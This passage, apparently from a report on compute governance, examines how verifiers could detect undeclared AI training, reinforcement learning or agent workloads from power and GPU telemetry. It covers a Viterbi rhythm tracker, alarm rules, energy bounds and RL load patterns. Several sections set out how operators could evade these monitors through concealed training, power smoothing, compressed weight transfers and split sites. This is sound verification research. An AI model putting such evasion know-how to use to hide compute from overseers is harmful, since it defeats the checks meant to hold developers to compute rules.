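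There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending in each bin. This leaves just 23 paths to extend at each new frame, so the whole search takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

A drifting rhythm scores well because the path follows it as it shifts. Noise also has a best path, but that path connects unrelated fluctuations and scores lower. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

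### Detection in simulated traces

In the main test, a large training run used 90% of the facility's AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The comparison traces had the same eight background jobs, with inference in place of the large run. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the comparison traces caused a false alarm.

| Typical size of the drift | Viterbi tracker | Test for a fixed frequency |
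|---|---|---|
| None | 100% detected | 98% detected |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | Not usable |

The last row is an extreme case because its drift of 1.5 Hz is larger than the tracker's whole frequency band. In every row, the tracker came within four percentage points of a near-ideal test that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of trace.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Each test used 200 comparison traces, so a 1% rate means that two of them exceeded the threshold. A different set of 200 could easily have produced a different threshold.

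The meter can be quite simple. The tracker detected nearly every run with two readings a second, but only 33% with one. It detected 94% of runs when the meter averaged power over half a second, and 32% when it averaged over a full second. When a cycle lasts exactly one second, a one-second average always contains one complete cycle, so every reading is the same. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter, which is common in measuring equipment, would need about 3.4 readings a second.

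Data centers' own monitoring may be too slow for this. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes power management at a 150-megawatt Meta cluster with 83,000 GPUs. The control system records power once a second and averages it over seven seconds, which is enough to protect circuit breakers but would erase a one-second rhythm. A verifier would probably have to install a faster meter even if the operator cooperated fully.

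### Watching for a whole day

A 1% false-alarm rate would produce roughly three false alarms a day, which is too many for a monitor that runs for months. But the verifier also gets thousands of chances to detect a large training run. To combine the traces, Kimpson and colleagues use a method that resembles a series of fair bets.

For each new trace, they calculate p, the share of about 5,000 training-free traces that score at least as high. They then multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by

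e = 1 / (2√p)

A trace that scores in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, one in the top quarter leaves it unchanged, and one with a very low score halves it. When no training is running, the factor averages 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. For the same reason, if the verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the monitoring lasts. Five traces in a row from the top 1%, which take 25 minutes to record, would trigger the alarm.

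In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms, which is consistent with a rate of 0.1%. However, the guarantee assumes that false alarms are independent. In a real facility, the same harmless machine might produce a high score in every trace, and multiplying those scores would then be certain to raise an alarm, even though the evidence was weak.

The rule also makes training harder to hide. Kimpson and colleagues simulated operators who knew exactly how the monitor worked and altered their training to avoid it. Against the strongest form of concealment they found, the monitor still caught 87% of runs within a day, but it would have missed most of the rest however long it ran. This concealment also required 93% more compute to reach the same loss (a measure of the model's errors), so a 90-day training run would take about 174 days on the same chips.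 Another form of concealment required 267% more compute, and the monitor caught every such run within six hours.

Those overhead figures come from training a model with 30 million weights on a single A100, an older data center GPU. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether hiding the workload would add as much overhead at that scale. They also tested a limited set of methods, so 87% is the result against the best attack they found, and a better attack might lower it.

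### Other rhythms, and missing ones

The tracker detects a periodic schedule, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a power controller that switched back and forth, and an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves. Three classifiers, all more complex than the tracker, labeled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

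Some of these rhythms occur in practice. Whenever its workload varied, the power draw of the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured fluctuated at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz because of the card's power management. This should matter less in a large facility, since the controllers on different cards are not synchronized and their fluctuations mostly cancel. Honest inference could be a bigger problem, because a group of servers that does only prefill under steady load, or works through a large batch of stored documents, may repeat similar steps at regular intervals.

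Gravitational-wave detectors also pick up unwanted rhythms from their own equipment, and researchers list the known ones so they can discard them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers make a similar list for each facility. The verifiers would need access to the site and would have to update the list when the operator changed its equipment.

A facility's power draw can also lack a clear rhythm during training even if the operator isn't trying to hide the work. Sudden swings of tens of megawatts can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a large US utility, caps fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz at 10 megawatts per facility. A job like the one in *EasyRider*, whose power swings by 28 megawatts, would probably exceed that limit unless the operator smoothed it.

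Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's smoothing software completely removed the pulses of training from a large cluster's power draw and slowed the job by less than 3%. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack of servers that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. A tracker might still find faint traces of the rhythm, but nobody seems to have tested this on a smoothed facility. Kimpson and colleagues did not model smoothing strong enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest a second meter closer to the chips, which could help if batteries or power supplies do the smoothing.

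This weakens the conclusion that hiding training adds a large overhead, because the figure of 93 to 267% applies only to operators who have to change the training itself. If ordinary grid rules lead most companies to smooth their power draw, the absence of a rhythm will be weak evidence that a facility isn't training.

The simulated inference traces are another weak point. Kimpson and colleagues made the fluctuations in these traces strong to make the test harder, but gave them no regular rhythm. If real inference services have one, the tracker will raise more false alarms than it did in the simulations. The researchers plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter next.

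### Training spread over several sites

If one training job runs at several data centers, their power should rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for this in the once-a-second readings that grid operators already collect at substations. They remove slow trends from each site's power, calculate how strongly the sites move together over the last 30 seconds, and summarize the result as an index. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the index for N sites is

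SI = [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With three sites, the index is 0.33 if their readings vary independently, 0.8 if the correlation between them is 0.7, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. An alarm sounds when the index stays high for long enough, and the same calculation estimates how much each site contributes.

The method needs no equipment at the data centers, so it would suit a verifier with access to the grid operator's data but not to the sites. But Chaudhary and colleagues tested it only on a simulated grid with three AI data centers. They also assume that the synchronized episodes last 10 to 30 seconds and that power spikes while GPUs communicate. In Ko and Zhu's model, the cycle lasts about a second and power falls during communication. Power use at different sites can also rise and fall together for other reasons, such as hot weather, which increases cooling at all of them.

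### Why different work can draw the same power

A rule based on a compute threshold also requires the verifier to know how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so one might hope to read the amount directly from the meter. Kimpson and colleagues describe the relation with a simple model:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy used per operation, and P₀ is the power the equipment draws regardless of how much it computes, for example for cooling.

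The meter measures only total power, P. If it reads 300 watts and overhead takes 80, 220 watts are left for computation. The chip could then be doing 200 trillion operations per second at 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or 100 trillion at 2.2 picojoules each. Both cases give the same reading, so a more accurate meter could not distinguish them.

The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and different calculations cause different amounts of switching. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it encodes them) changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of 1.88. Where the chip stored the numbers changed it by a factor of only 1.04, though this would probably be larger for work that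 reads more from memory. They could not control the supply voltage, but they estimate that it adds a factor of about 1.5.

Many different workloads can therefore produce the same power trace, and no calculation can recover from the trace which of them ran.

### How much undeclared computation remains possible

A verifier can still use the total energy to set an upper limit on how much computation could have taken place beyond the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator has declared some work, that other checks have confirmed this work ran, and that nobody has tampered with the meter.

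The verifier doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work should have used, only a range. It also knows the overhead only within a range. The gap between the lowest and highest plausible totals is energy that the verifier cannot assign to anything in particular. Dividing that energy by the least that an undeclared operation could use gives the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the reading. As a share of the chip's capacity, this is

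energy bound = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_min + ΔE₀ / (r_min × C_max)

The symbols are:

- h: the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses
- r_low and r_high: the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation
- r_min: the lowest plausible energy per undeclared operation
- ΔE₀: the width of the range for the overhead energy during the period
- C_max: the number of operations the chip could do in that period at full speed, in the number format of the declared work

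The undeclared work must also fit on the chip in the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here γ is the chip's top speed in the undeclared work's format divided by its top speed in the declared work's format. It is 1 if both use the same format. The final bound is the smaller of the two results.

Suppose the declared work uses half the chip's capacity, so h = 0.5. Let the cost uncertainty, (r_high − r_low) / r_min, be 0.4 and the overhead term be 0.1. The energy bound is then

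0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3

With γ = 1, the capacity limit is 0.5, so the energy bound applies. The power reading is consistent with undeclared computation equal to 30% of what the chip could have done at full speed, but also with none.

The bound depends strongly on how much work the operator declares. With the same uncertainties, it would be 0.1 for a chip declared idle, because there is no declared work to misjudge. It would also be 0.1 for a chip that is 90% occupied, because little time is left for undeclared work. The bound is highest, at 0.36, when the chip is declared 64% occupied.

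### The values for an A100

With energy measurements from an A100, the worst case is 1.16, assuming the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used a common 16-bit format. The bound can exceed the chip's full capacity because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the undeclared work also has to use 16 bits, the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the concern is secret training of a frontier model, which is unlikely to rely on 8-bit arithmetic.

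The 1.16 figure may be too pessimistic, since it combines the least favorable value of every uncertain quantity, and those values may never occur together in a real workload. To find out how much of this uncertainty is real, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy. In one pair, the second run also performed undeclared operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and its energy was still within the range they would accept as honest. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

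More information can lower the bound considerably. In the table, each row keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared computation it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
| Undeclared operations use at least as much energy as those in two language model workloads tested on the A100 | 0.071 |
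| The GPU was active for the whole period, so its overhead was not that of a cold, unused card | 0.059 |

The largest improvements depend on conditions that a verifier can't yet meet or confirm. Running the work again helps only if the verifier knows the original chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and therefore its energy use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. No method for checking it independently is ready for use, although an antenna near the rack might detect it. The third row is an assumption about what the operator would want to compute, and the measurements behind it cover only two workloads. So 0.059 is best read as what power readings could contribute to a much larger set of checks.

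All these values come from single A100s, with energy readings from the cards' own counters. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a version of the bound for a whole facility, where the operator can divide the declared work among many chips in different ways. The overhead would also be harder to estimate. Planners at Meta's cluster set aside 300 kilowatts of every 3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment, but actual use sometimes exceeded the plan in summer.

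Even a small share of a large facility's capacity can matter. By a rough calculation, 10,000 A100s running at their top 16-bit speed could do about 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the single-GPU figures applied to all of them, 0.059 of that capacity would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and 0.41 would be about four times the threshold. These would be 8-bit operations, so they would not translate directly into training a frontier model. But a regulator could not prove from energy readings alone that no such run had taken place.

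Power readings are much more conclusive when they are very low. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips cannot do a large training run without enough power to operate. A verifier could confirm that the chips lack this power with a meter and knowledge of any generators on the site, and perhaps with thermal imaging. This would work for a data center that its owner had agreed to shut down, but not for one busy with permitted work.

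### A pattern and a quantity

The tracker and the bound use different information from the same power trace. The tracker subtracts the average power and compares each frequency only with others in the same frame, so its result doesn't depend on how much energy the facility used. The bound starts from the total energy, regardless of when the facility used it. One method can therefore work well where the other fails.

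If a facility declares only inference but its power rises and falls about once a second, the tracker can detect that pattern even when the total energy matches the declaration exactly. But the verifier can't tell from the detection how large the training run is, or whether it is large enough to break a rule. Kimpson and colleagues note that under an agreement that allowed small training runs, the verifier would have to estimate the size of a detected run from the energy total, which gives only a loose bound on the amount of computation.

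Undeclared inference, such as a large number of unreported agents, poses the reverse problem. The demands of many independent users largely average out, so the agents may produce no regular rhythm for the tracker to follow. In that case, the verifier has only the energy bound, which can't distinguish those agents from a declared service that used slightly more energy per operation than expected.

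## Reinforcement learning, where inference and training mix

The experiments described so far mostly treated training and inference as separate jobs. Reinforcement learning combines them. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers mostly use it late in development to improve reasoning and tool use, and it can take a large share of the computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that it took about 1.4 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, or 17% of the total excluding data generation.

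None of the detection experiments included reinforcement learning. The closest were disguised runs that mixed training with inference. Rahman and Tajdari used 2 to 20 times as much inference as training in some of these runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp added decoy inference to fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker for training that repeats a cycle about once a second. Any claim about how these methods would handle reinforcement learning is therefore a prediction, based on measurements of how reinforcement learning systems load their hardware.

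### One step

Suppose a model is learning to fix software bugs. It receives a bug report and makes several separate attempts, each in its own copy of the code, calling tools until it finishes. A program then runs the tests and scores each attempt. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) uses GRPO, a method that compares each score with those of the other attempts at the same task. Before the weights are updated, the GPUs run a forward pass over the finished attempts to calculate the probability the model assigned to each token. The system then updates the weights and copies them to the GPUs that will generate the next attempts.

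| Phase | Work on the GPU | What the readings should resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Prefill and decode, repeated over many turns if the model uses tools | A language model service |
| Tool calls | None for the attempt that is waiting | An idle GPU, unless other attempts fill the gap |
| Scoring | None if a program checks the result; inference if another model judges it | An idle GPU or inference |
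| Token probabilities | Forward passes over complete texts | Prefill |
| Update | Forward pass, backward pass, optimizer update | Training |
| Weight transfer | Little arithmetic, but a lot of data movement | Loading a model |

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed these phases while training a model with 8 billion weights on software repair, using 32 H800 GPUs. The average step took 366 seconds, with 54% spent on generation, 23% on training, and 15% on starting the software environments. Steps in which some environments failed averaged 513 seconds, and most of the time before the update went to starting environments.

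Other systems spend a larger share of each step generating. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000 or higher. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier figures of 70% to over 90%, but itself measured 49% and 58%. Longer answers raise the share because decode produces one token at a time, while the update can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

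Generation takes less than half of the arithmetic, however. A model needs about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it. If the update uses every generated token, the update accounts for 60 to 75% of the operations, depending on whether one counts the separate pass for token probabilities. Yet Morrison and colleagues report that generation used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. A verifier who estimated training's share of the work from energy would get a much lower figure than one who counted operations.

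### Shared and separate GPUs

In some systems, the same GPUs alternate between generating outputs and updating the model. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with 235 billion weights that ran this way, on 256 and 128 GPUs. A classifier that monitors each GPU continuously has a good chance of detecting the training phase. In a step like the one Gao and colleagues timed, training lasts about 84 seconds, long enough for three or four overlapping 30-second windows containing only training. A single five-second recording at a random moment would catch the training phase only about a quarter of the time.

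Other systems give each task its own GPUs. The two groups can take turns, or they can work at the same time if the developer accepts attempts from a slightly older version of the model. The split between them varies widely:

- Gao and colleagues report a production run at Alibaba, on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generating GPUs for each updating one.
- *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent that operates computers, used 256 GPUs for each task.
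- Sharma and colleagues tested some setups with 8 generating and 32 updating GPUs, on texts of at most 4,096 tokens.

When generation and updating run on separate GPUs, the generating GPUs can draw more power than the updating ones, reversing the usual difference between inference and training. Morrison and colleagues found that generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while updating GPUs averaged only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts. They describe the generating side as "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment." If an idle GPU draws about 80 watts (an assumption), the updating GPUs would have drawn roughly 280 to 640 watts while working. Power readings over short windows could therefore still reveal the training, but a daily average would make the updating GPUs look underused.

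Ordinary energy saving can also change the readings. Sharma and colleagues built a controller that sets separate clock speeds for generation and training. In one of their tests with fixed speeds, the training GPUs ran at 810 megahertz, compared with a normal peak of 1,980, and the whole job ran less than 2% slower. A classifier that relies on the usual power draw and clock speeds of training might not recognize that such a GPU is training.

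### Copying the new weights

The generating GPUs need new weights after every update or every few updates. *WeightBridge* (2026), a paper on software for these transfers, notes that modern systems typically have one training engine that sends weights to several inference engines. Gao and colleagues measured the size of the weights as 15 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights and 61 gigabytes for one with 32 billion. Sending the larger model between clusters took 9.4 seconds over a fast 400-gigabit network and 29.6 seconds over 200-gigabit Ethernet.

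Transfers can be much faster. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of models with up to a trillion parameters from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. The training GPUs write directly into the inference GPUs' memory without involving the software on the receiving machines. That software's logs might therefore not record the transfer, though counters in the network cards should.

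The new weights also make the KV cache out of date, because it was computed with the old ones. The inference engines in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) recompute their caches after every weight transfer, which means a long prefill for each unfinished attempt. Suppose four H100s hold one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model and have 32 attempts in progress, each 10,000 tokens long. At 40% of peak speed, rebuilding the caches would take about 13 seconds, and every copy of the model would rebuild its caches at about the same time. One reading a second should be enough to record that burst.

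### A cluster with 80 generating and 20 updating GPUs

Suppose a cluster is training a 32-billion-weight model, with 80 GPUs generating attempts and 20 updating the weights. Each step takes six minutes, and the updating GPUs spend three quarters of that time waiting, as they did for Olmo 3.

At a typical moment, 80 of the 100 GPUs are doing inference, 15 are idle and 5 are training. A perfect per-chip classifier would label 5% of GPU time as training, which would be misleading about the cluster as a whole because all 100 GPUs are part of one training run.

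A facility meter would probably not help much. With the power figures from Olmo 3, the updating GPUs would draw 5 to 8% of the cluster's GPU power, whereas the large training run in Kimpson and colleagues' main test used 90%. The steps would also repeat too slowly for their tracker, since a six-minute step is longer than the five-minute trace. The updates within a step may be too far apart as well. Zhou and colleagues' system split each batch into eight smaller ones, and dividing an 84-second training phase that way would give one update about every ten seconds, well below the range of frequencies the tracker searches.

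The weight transfers are more promising. With four GPUs per copy, each generating GPU receives about 15 gigabytes at every update, 240 times a day. This averages about 40 megabytes per second, far more than the 85 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart estimated for a whole group of GPUs doing inference. A verifier could look for moments when all 80 generating GPUs receive similar amounts of data, then check whether the 20 updating GPUs were busy just before and whether a burst of prefill followed. The nine NVML counters might be enough, because they include data received over PCIe, the link through which a network card normally reaches the GPU.

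This reasoning is based on how the systems work, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. If it works, it would help determine whether inference serves outside users or feeds training inside the lab, which readings from a single GPU cannot show. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference on governance depend crucially on this distinction. The same software can do both jobs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one inference library that serves customers and also generates attempts for reinforcement learning. *ROSE* (2026) runs the generation on GPUs that also serve users.

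Honest services also load weights when a company releases a new version or starts more copies to meet demand, and Laguna's system can start a new deployment in seconds. But these transfers would normally come from storage, reach only some of the GPUs, and follow demand or a release schedule. Hundreds of transfers a day to the same GPUs, each just after a burst of training elsewhere, would be hard to explain as releases or added copies.

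Ordinary engineering could still make the pattern harder to detect. In Gao and colleagues' system, new weights go into a shared store and the generating GPUs fetch them when convenient, so no traffic passes directly between the training and generating GPUs, and the arrivals may be spread out over time. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduces the data sent by up to about 100 times while still giving the generating GPUs exactly the same weights. At that reduction, each GPU in the example would receive about 150 megabytes per update instead of 15 gigabytes, so the verifier would have to rely more on timing than on volume.

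Compression also weakens the cap of one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart proposed for connections between groups of GPUs. Sending 61 gigabytes at that speed would take more than five days, but compressing the data to a hundredth of its size would cut this to about 81 minutes. The longest step in Alibaba's production run took 90 minutes, so some developers might accept the delay. For a model with 405 billion weights, the compressed transfer would take about 18 hours.

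The two groups may be in different buildings. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a system with its updating GPUs in one data center and its generating GPUs in another. A step took 68 seconds, and each generating GPU waited 7.8 seconds for weights before the researchers improved the transfer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) sent weights through relay servers to generating machines around the world. A verifier at one of those sites would find only inference and regular large downloads from a server that might not belong to the developer.

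### What the model is being trained to do

Even if a verifier recognized reinforcement learning, the update would reveal almost nothing about what the model was being trained to do. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a system for training models to use tools, turns each attempt into a sequence of tokens and marks the ones the model produced, because it trains only on those. Text returned by a tool stays in the sequence as context. A solved mathematics problem can take the same form, with a score attached. The GPUs performing the update run the same operations on both, and only the sequence lengths differ.

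Telemetry from the generating GPUs contains more clues, the most obvious of which is idle time. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that GPUs can be idle for more than half of the running time when tools are slow. GPUs also wait when no tool is involved. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish its share of answers was idle for about 76% of the generation phase because answers on other GPUs were longer.

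Software can also remove most of the waiting. MCP-Universe RL runs many attempts at once, so that some generate while others wait for tools. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports average GPU utilization of 93.2% with one agent-training system and 45.2% with another. The presence or absence of pauses is therefore poor evidence of whether a model is learning to use tools, since training can keep a GPU busy and deployed agents also pause while their tools run.

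The number of turns is probably a better clue, since it affects the balance between prefill and decode. Gao and colleagues list 30 to 50 turns for software repair and fewer than five for mathematics with tools. They found that tasks with many turns spend more time on prefill, while those with few turns and long reasoning spend more on decode. A verifier might use power or memory traffic to tell these two kinds of task apart. But FrozenLake, a simple game, takes 20 to 100 turns, so a high number of turns doesn't mean the model is learning anything useful or dangerous.

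Output length is even harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 9,839 tokens for mathematics and 49 for search tasks, so long outputs can come from closed problems and short ones from tool use. Lengths also change as the model learns. In one agent-training test in *Libra* (2026), the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to about 11,500 tokens. A signature recorded at the start of training might no longer fit a few days later, even if the workload's purpose had not changed.

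Readings from CPU machines might help, because agents need environments to act in. Qwen-CUA's training kept up to 2,000 computer environments active at once. But training on closed problems can also keep many CPUs busy, since checking a programming answer means running the code. The two categories also overlap. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trained a reasoning model that could run code while solving a problem, and a single batch could trigger thousands of these runs.

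What the model learns depends on the tasks and on how the system scores them, and the scoring may not happen on the monitored GPUs. Mellum2's developers ran scoring on a separate cluster so it would not compete with generation and training. A verifier could measure how busy that cluster was, but would have to read the tasks and the scoring programs to find out what behavior they rewarded.

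## One coding agent alone on a server

An agent should be easiest to detect when it has a server to itself, because the chip sits idle while the agent's tools run. On a shared server, other work fills much of that idle time. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) reports tests in which a single H100 served an average of 17 agents at once.

Luo and colleagues measured the easy case by giving a server 50 software-repair tasks, one after another. They compared the power readings with those from two kinds of work that used no tools. In one, the same model solved mathematics problems one at a time. In the other, it answered chat prompts arriving at 1 to 16 per second, with continuous batching. They were studying where the energy goes, so any conclusion about detecting agents is an inference from their numbers.

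### How they measured power

The server had two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, each able to draw up to 600 watts, and two 48-core Intel processors. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights, which were split across both GPUs.

The GPU readings came from NVML's energy counter, which adds up all the energy a GPU has used. The average power between two readings is therefore

power = (later reading − earlier reading) / time between them

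A brief spike between readings still adds to the energy total, but instantaneous power readings could miss it. Intel's counters covered the processors and memory, and the management controller covered the whole server. Subtracting what the GPUs, processors and memory used from the server's total leaves what the fans and other parts used, plus power conversion losses.

The Intel counters and the management controller gave processor power readings within 0.6% of each other, but Luo and colleagues had no external meter to check the server's total power.

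### Bursts and pauses

The two GPUs together drew about 800 watts at near 100% utilization while the model was generating, and about 150 watts at near zero utilization while a tool ran. The CPUs ran commands and tests during these pauses, so the power of the whole server stayed elevated.

The 150 watts probably shows only that a model is loaded and waiting. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs in an academic cluster once a second for 31 days. A GPU with a program loaded but nothing to do drew much more power than an unused one. In one job on an L40S, a mid-range data center GPU, it drew about 110 watts with the program loaded and about 35 watts when unused. The difference persisted when they extended the pause to 34 minutes. A GPU waiting for a tool and a GPU waiting for a customer should therefore settle at about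 the same power level.

The bursts might reveal more than the pauses. Luo and colleagues found in their tests that turns tended to take longer as a task went on, which they attribute to the growing history the model has to read. Average power hardly changed. A verifier might therefore look for bursts that gradually lengthen, then become short again when a new task starts.

This clue may depend on how the server handles its cache. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks down one software-repair run turn by turn. Because the server had kept the KV cache, prefill time followed the amount of newly added text, not the length of the whole history. Decode time followed output length. With good caching, the bursts might lengthen very little.

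### Average power

The averages do not separate the agent from the other work.

| Workload | GPUs (watts) | Processors (watts) | Whole server (watts) | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 785 | 333 | 1,406 | 24 | 58.4 |
| Competition mathematics, one problem at a time | 840 | 337 | 1,430 | 48 | 29.8 |
| Chat, 1 request per second | 662 | 342 | 1,185 | 401 | 2.96 |
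| Chat, 16 requests per second | 802 | 340 | 1,375 | 1,494 | 0.92 |

(The agent's token rate and the power figures for mathematics are calculated from the published energy per token.)

The agent's GPUs drew 17 watts less than those of the busy chat service, a difference of about 2%. The lightly loaded chat service's GPUs drew the least, so a verifier who expected the agent's pauses to give it the lowest average power would pick the wrong workload.

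The GPUs' share of the server's power doesn't distinguish the agent from the lightly loaded chat service, since it was 55.8% with the agent and 55.9% with chat. The processors' average power was also nearly the same in every row. Luo and colleagues say that shell commands contribute to the processors' steady power draw during agent work, but tools can't be the main reason for the level of that draw, because the processors drew about as much during mathematics, which used no tools.

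An operator can also change the power level deliberately. When Luo and colleagues limited each GPU to 600 or 400 watts, mathematics tasks ran at about 48 tokens per second either way, because memory bandwidth was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, the speed fell to about a third of that.

### How much of the time the GPUs paused

The averages give a rough estimate of how long the pauses lasted in total. Let x be the share of time the GPUs spent at 150 watts, and assume they drew 800 watts the rest of the time. Then

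800(1 − x) + 150x = 785

x = (800 − 785) / (800 − 150) ≈ 0.023

So the pauses took up about 2% of the time. The average task used 2,989 kilojoules, which at 1,406 watts takes about 35 minutes, so the pauses added up to roughly 50 seconds per task.

This estimate is sensitive to rounding because it depends on a difference of only 15 watts. If the bursts averaged 840 watts, as in mathematics, the pauses would take up 8% of the time, or nearly three minutes per task. In either case, a typical five-minute recording would contain less than half a minute of low power, and some recordings might contain none. This agent kept the GPUs busy more than 90% of the time, even with a server to itself.

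The pauses are also too short to explain why the agent produced tokens at half the speed of the mathematics workload. Most of the extra time probably went to reading new text and to decoding with a long context, both of which keep the GPUs busy. That time would look like ordinary inference on a power meter.

### The 63-fold difference in energy per token

The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the chat service at 16 requests per second. That sounds like an unmistakable signature, but energy per token is a ratio:

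energy per token = power / tokens per second

The server drew only 2% more power with the agent than with the chat service. Nearly all of the difference in energy per token came from the token rate, which was 62 times as high with the chat service. A power meter doesn't measure the token rate, so its readings are almost the same for both workloads.

Even if a verifier had token counts, high energy use per token would not identify an agent. The mathematics workload, which involved no tools, used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy chat service, mainly because the server handled one problem at a time instead of a batch. The agent's tool calls and long histories account for only the remaining factor of two. A server reserved for a single user's chatbot would also use a very large amount of energy per token.

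### Tasks with longer pauses

Other agents leave the GPU waiting for much longer. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* timed five systems that combine a language model with tools. The tests used models of up to 32 billion weights on two machines, one with the same type of GPU as Luo and colleagues' server and one with an H200.

A chemistry agent spent up to 88% of its time calculating the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules on the CPU. With medium-sized molecules, the language model took more than half the time. A coding agent spent 25% or 38% of its time running code on the first machine, depending on the set of problems, and up to 65% on the second. The second machine's H200 finished the model's part sooner, so the CPU's part made up a larger share of the time. The same agent can thus have more noticeable pauses on a better GPU.

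The first machine's 25 to 38% is still far above the 2 to 8% estimated for Luo and colleagues' agent. A likely reason is that their agent reasoned at length. It produced about 51,000 output tokens per task, which would take 18 minutes to generate even at the speed of the mathematics runs.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Tools took up 60% of the time between a developer's request and the final answer. Half of the tool calls lasted about 0.3 seconds or less, but the 4% that lasted over a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. Telemetry read once per second would therefore miss most of the pauses during tool calls but record nearly all of the time spent in them.

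Over a whole session, the agent spent 92% of the time waiting for the human, and the model was generating for only about 3%. Much of the waiting came from sessions that people left open for hours or days. If a company reserved a GPU for one of these developers, the GPU's readings would mostly look like those from an idle chatbot.

Some tools run on the GPU, so a tool call does not always leave it idle. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (Lu and Reda, 2026) tested 19 tools and found that 11, including speech recognition and image classification, ran more than five times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. If an agent ran one of these tools on the same GPU as its model, the pause could largely disappear from the power readings.

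An agent's tool call may start a training run. *IdleSpec* (2026) tested an agent on a set of machine learning tasks that involve training and evaluating models, and tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the model reasoned. If that training ran on a monitored GPU, a classifier could correctly label most of the recording as training and still miss the agent that started it.

### Activity on the host

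Readings from the host, the computer that contains the GPUs, could show what happens during a pause. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and memory use once a second while Claude Code worked on 144 software tasks. Claude Code used a cloud model for 33 tasks and a model on a local GPU for the other 111.

Processor use averaged 13% of one core with the cloud model and 8% with the local one, on a machine with 24 cores. This low use may help explain why processor power barely distinguished the agent from the other workloads in Luo and colleagues' tests.

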